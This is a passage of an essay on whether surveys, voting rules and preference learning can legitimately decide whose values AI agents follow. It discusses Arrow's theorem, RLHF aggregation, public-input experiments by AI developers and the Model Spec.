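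In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) argues for reforming work rather than choosing between a future full of work and one without it. Reform would leave room for people who want fewer hours and people who want better jobs.

Scripter accepts that people can find meaning outside work, and that some other sources may be better. He replies that people can't simply exchange one source for another, because what gives someone's life meaning depends on their history. The furniture company's buyer has spent fifteen years learning about timber, and much of who she is comes from that. A choir might become important to her, but it wouldn't use what she knows or restore her standing with the mills.

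This argument applies mainly to a transition period, when some people have lost their work to AI but most others are still employed and society still expects people to have jobs. Young people who never trained as buyers would not lose what she has lost. The speed of the change therefore matters, and an agent's design does not determine it. A company that introduced agents only as its buyers retired would spare them much of this loss, but its rivals would need to be willing to wait too.

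## Whether a technical procedure can settle whose values agents follow

Many of the cases so far come down to a choice between people's values. Someone has to decide which measure of fairness a hiring agent should satisfy, or how much skilled work the furniture company's buyer should keep. Engineers have an ambitious reply to anyone who calls such choices political, which is to build the procedure for making them as well:

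1. Software can ask very large numbers of people how they want agents to behave.
2. A formula can combine their answers into one set of principles.
3. Developers can train agents to follow those principles, and test whether they do.
4. So agents can follow society's values without engineers or politicians imposing their own.

Assuming that agents are reliable means assuming most of the third step. The proposal also has an advantage over elections, which come every few years and bundle hundreds of issues into one vote. A survey on a single behaviour could be run next week.

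### Three people and three priorities

Suppose a town buys an agent to arrange home care for elderly residents. The agent can put privacy first by telling care companies as little as possible, speed first by booking whichever carer is free soonest, or cost first by booking the cheapest. The town asks three residents to rank these priorities.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Privacy | Speed | Cost |
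| Ben | Speed | Cost | Privacy |
| Chloe | Cost | Privacy | Speed |

Ana and Chloe prefer privacy to speed, Ana and Ben prefer speed to low cost, and Ben and Chloe prefer low cost to privacy. Each priority loses to another by two votes to one, although each resident's own ranking is consistent. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual views, call this a cycle.

Voting in two rounds would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the town first votes between privacy and speed, privacy wins and then loses to cost. If it starts with speed against cost, privacy wins overall, and if it starts with cost against privacy, speed does. A programmer who fixed the order would be choosing the town's policy, perhaps without noticing.

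### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids every such problem. If there are at least three options and at least two voters (but not infinitely many), no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Any rankings: the rule works however people rank the options.
- Coherence: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Unanimity, or the Pareto principle: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
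- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails on coherence, as the residents' cycle shows. A points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second, fails on independence. Under the residents' original rankings, all three priorities get three points. If Ben then decides that he cares more about privacy than cost, while still putting speed first, privacy gets four points and speed still gets three. Privacy now beats speed, though nobody has changed how they rank those two.

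The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The town could ask for scores from 0 to 10 instead. Suppose Ana gives privacy 10, speed 6 and cost 0; Ben gives speed 10, cost 5 and privacy 0; and Chloe gives cost 10, privacy 3 and speed 0. Speed wins with 16 points, ahead of cost with 15 and privacy with 13. But Chloe, who likes speed least, can make privacy win with 17 by exaggerating her score for it to 7. Scoring also assumes that Ana's 10 expresses as much concern as Ben's.

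Some questions don't produce cycles. Suppose the residents are deciding how many care companies may see a person's file, their favourite numbers are one, three and ten, and each resident prefers numbers closer to their favourite. Three would then beat any other number. So a good rule may exist for a particular question, but someone still has to pick it, and nobody can defend that choice by saying the rule has no drawbacks.

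### Learning from people's comparisons

Developers already combine people's preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, software learns to give each answer a score that predicts their comparisons, and the developer trains the model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, calculates the chance that someone prefers one answer to another from the difference between the two scores.

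Scores of this kind can't represent a cycle. If the three residents each compare every pair of priorities once, all three priorities get the same score. If Ben answers every question twice, speed wins five comparisons, cost four and privacy three, so the agent learns to put speed first only because Ben gave more answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the standard method scores each answer by adding up its weighted features, it can even rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. They also designed rules that avoid this, so better engineering can remove some of the method's faults.

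Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws a broader lesson from population ethics, which compares outcomes for populations of different sizes and make-up. Philosophers in that field have proved that no complete ranking of outcomes satisfies several strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley uses these proofs to show that a system that respects the intuitions must leave some outcomes unranked or divide its confidence among several rankings, and derives a minimum for how uncertain it must be. An agent built this way would sometimes have no answer, so the town would need someone the agent could refer the decision to.

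### Where the value choices go

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that collecting and combining people's views moves moral choices into the design of the procedure. Designers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to use to combine them. In the town, for example, they would have to decide whether to ask only the people who receive care or also their families, the carers and the taxpayers.

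One of their examples shows how much the rule matters even when nobody disputes the facts. A content moderation agent has to decide whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Protecting children counts in favour of removing it. Its historical importance and its public-domain status, which is assumed in the example, count in favour of keeping it. A rule that requires at least two considerations in favour of an option permits only keeping the photograph, while a rule that excludes any option with a consideration against it permits neither keeping nor removing the photograph.

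Some choices don't need a collective answer. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which leaves certain matters to the individual. Someone who objects to nudity can have a phone that blocks it, whatever other people think. The town could let Ana tell the agent to protect her privacy and Ben tell it to hurry. This purely technical remedy would remove much of the cycle. But if taxpayers cover the cost of care, Ana and Ben can't decide that part of the question individually.

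### What developers have tried

The early experiments were promising. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

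In 2024, Google DeepMind published tests of a system that helps small groups find common ground. It reads each member's opinion, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to members' criticism. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system found wording that people could accept, but it had no power to make decisions.

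A more recent attempt, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

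The 80% average agreement with the Spec is less informative than it looks. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. The average could also mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec on one comparison in five, or that one person in five disagrees with it much more often than the rest. The second pattern would be more worrying, because the Spec would repeatedly go against the same people.

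OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. Researchers read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and a reasoning model searched for changes that would bring the Spec closer to the rankings. The researchers noticed things the model missed, such as how much participants wanted a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but their method would not work for very large numbers of people. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

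The reviewers had reasons not to adopt every popular change. Participants judged single conversations, so they might approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone sent a million of them. Ranking four answers did not prompt them to think about this, though a longer discussion might have.

Language models could make such exercises much larger, by summarising debates or predicting how people would vote. Lazar and Manuali (2026), in *Using LLMs to Advance Democratic Values*, argue that optimism about these uses has outpaced the evidence, and ask whether they advance democratic values or only simulate democratic processes. Larger exercises would also be more attractive targets for manipulation. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's combined values to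 bias the AI systems that follow them. Identity checks could stop a care company from answering the town's survey a thousand times, but not from frightening residents with advertisements about slow care.

### A good aggregate and a legitimate decision

A pollster who measures public opinion perfectly still has no authority to appoint the prime minister. Legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds other people, depends on who authorised the decision and who can contest or revise it, not on how accurately opinion was measured. A legislature can legitimately pass a law that most voters dislike, and voters can replace the legislators.

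Taiwan's assembly on fake advertisements used AI to combine proposals much as a company might. The main difference was what happened to the result.

| Process | Who gave their views | Who made the final decision | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI |
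| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 citizens | The legislature | The legislature, which voters can replace |

A vote on who decides and by what rule would need a rule of its own, and so would a vote on that rule. Political institutions have the same difficulty. The United States Constitution came into force once nine states had ratified it, a threshold the Constitution itself set, although the earlier agreement between the states required all thirteen to consent to changes. Americans came to accept it anyway, and they could amend it. A technical procedure could gain acceptance in the same way, but that would take years of people using it, losing under it and still respecting the result.

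### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

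Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how authority is divided. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the town's agent ran on an OpenAI model, an elderly resident whose care it arranged might hold none of these roles. Under the value of care, the model should attend to the circumstances of people it affects, so the agent should be considerate towards her, but she would still have no one to hear her complaint.

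There is a good case for letting the company set firm boundaries. A majority of users might want help with something that endangers a few people, and those few could never outvote them. Companies also make most product decisions without a vote, and a customer who dislikes the result can usually buy something else. That defence weakens when a product affects people who never chose it, or when customers have no alternative, which Pettit would call domination.

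Democratic constitutions protect minorities in a similar way, by making some rules hard to change. But a constitution also binds the government that applies it, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its own boundaries. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in the hierarchy, the less likely public input was to change it. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that developers and users can't override.

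Publishing the Spec lets outsiders criticise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in a hard case. OpenAI can act on that criticism or ignore it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it wants AI that more people can "help shape", which is weaker than promising them a right to decide.

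### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel, whose split between technical and normative questions came up earlier, thinks that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, rather than for true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, develop this into an argument about what alignment should aim at:

1. People whose lives an AI system influences are owed a justification for how it operates.
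2. In a pluralistic society, they hold different beliefs about what is valuable, so a justification that depends on one group's beliefs won't do for everyone.
3. Following the user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, does not provide such a justification. These standards also give too little guidance when several parties are involved.
4. Principles that come from a fair process can be justified to everyone, and can vary with the setting.
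5. So those principles are the right target.

By this argument, it would be wrong for the agent in the town simply to obey the council's purchasing officer, because the residents have claims too and nobody has justified the policy to them. People disagree about fair processes as well as about values, which a critic could raise as an objection, but their disagreement about processes is often narrower. For example, people of different religions who would never agree on a moral code may still accept a jury chosen by lot.

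The hardest step is getting from an ideal process to a real one. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from principles that people would agree on after fair deliberation. Because time and other resources are limited, it proposes that AI systems approximate that agreement. An agent could then decide thousands of small cases without consulting people about each one. Ana might still object that she never agreed to anything, and that the agent has guessed wrongly about what she would accept. An approximation is more defensible if she can correct it.

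*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that the people concerned negotiate standards suited to an agent's social role. The standards for a care agent might require it to keep sending a familiar carer, even if the average resident prefers a cheaper one. Agreeing on such standards is more manageable than finding the values of all humanity, but the residents and the care companies would still have to negotiate on reasonably equal terms.

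### Whose values count in practice

Critics doubt that developers usually ask whose values they are using. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow.

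These percentages are less firm than they appear. Smart and colleagues found the papers by starting from four influential works, including the best-known ones on learning from human feedback, so a focus on preferences is unsurprising. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their agreement score, corrected for chance, was only 0.22 out of 1, though such scores tend to be low when most papers get the same answer. The sample also ends before the latest work on pluralism. Still, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in a 2022 paper, which Smart and colleagues quote, that their method aligned a model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

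*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists the decisions that organisations make before any formula combines people's answers: who compares the answers, what instructions those people get, how to resolve disagreements, and when to use AI in place of people. Sarkar and Faik want analysts to examine why an organisation made these choices, for example to save money or to satisfy a regulator. Publishing the data alone might not reveal those reasons. If a company settles disagreements between annotators by majority vote, for instance, its final dataset may contain no trace of the minority's answers.

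In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, people's inability to see or check what the system does, and conflict over whose goals it serves. A system can largely avoid the first two and still serve one group while harming another. In predictive policing, the communities most affected by the software have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs, and regards this as a problem that institutions have to keep managing. Engineers could help by reporting results for each group instead of one average, so that a group that always fares worse could use the results as proof.

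### What a procedure has to borrow

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and training on written principles all fail to make morally controversial outputs legitimate. They would put less effort into involving the public in training and more into making AI answerable to the people it affects. Their model is unelected officials, such as those in public health. Few people vote for these officials or take part in their daily decisions, but many accept the decisions because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge.

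The town could combine this model with the technical procedure. Software could reach residents who never attend meetings, group their comments, and show the council that their preferences form a cycle instead of hiding it behind a tie-breaking rule. It could also estimate how long people would wait under each policy, and later test whether the agent follows the one the council chose. The council would still have to decide who gets a say, authorize the spending of taxpayers' money, give an official the power to overturn a booking, and set a date for reconsidering the policy. If the council decides against privacy, Ana can appeal in her own case and campaign against the councillors at the next election.

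No council of this kind exists for a model with users in almost every country. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different perspectives, and an elected legislature could authorise one for its own country. But a government could also use that power to silence its critics, so its citizens would need courts that could stop it.
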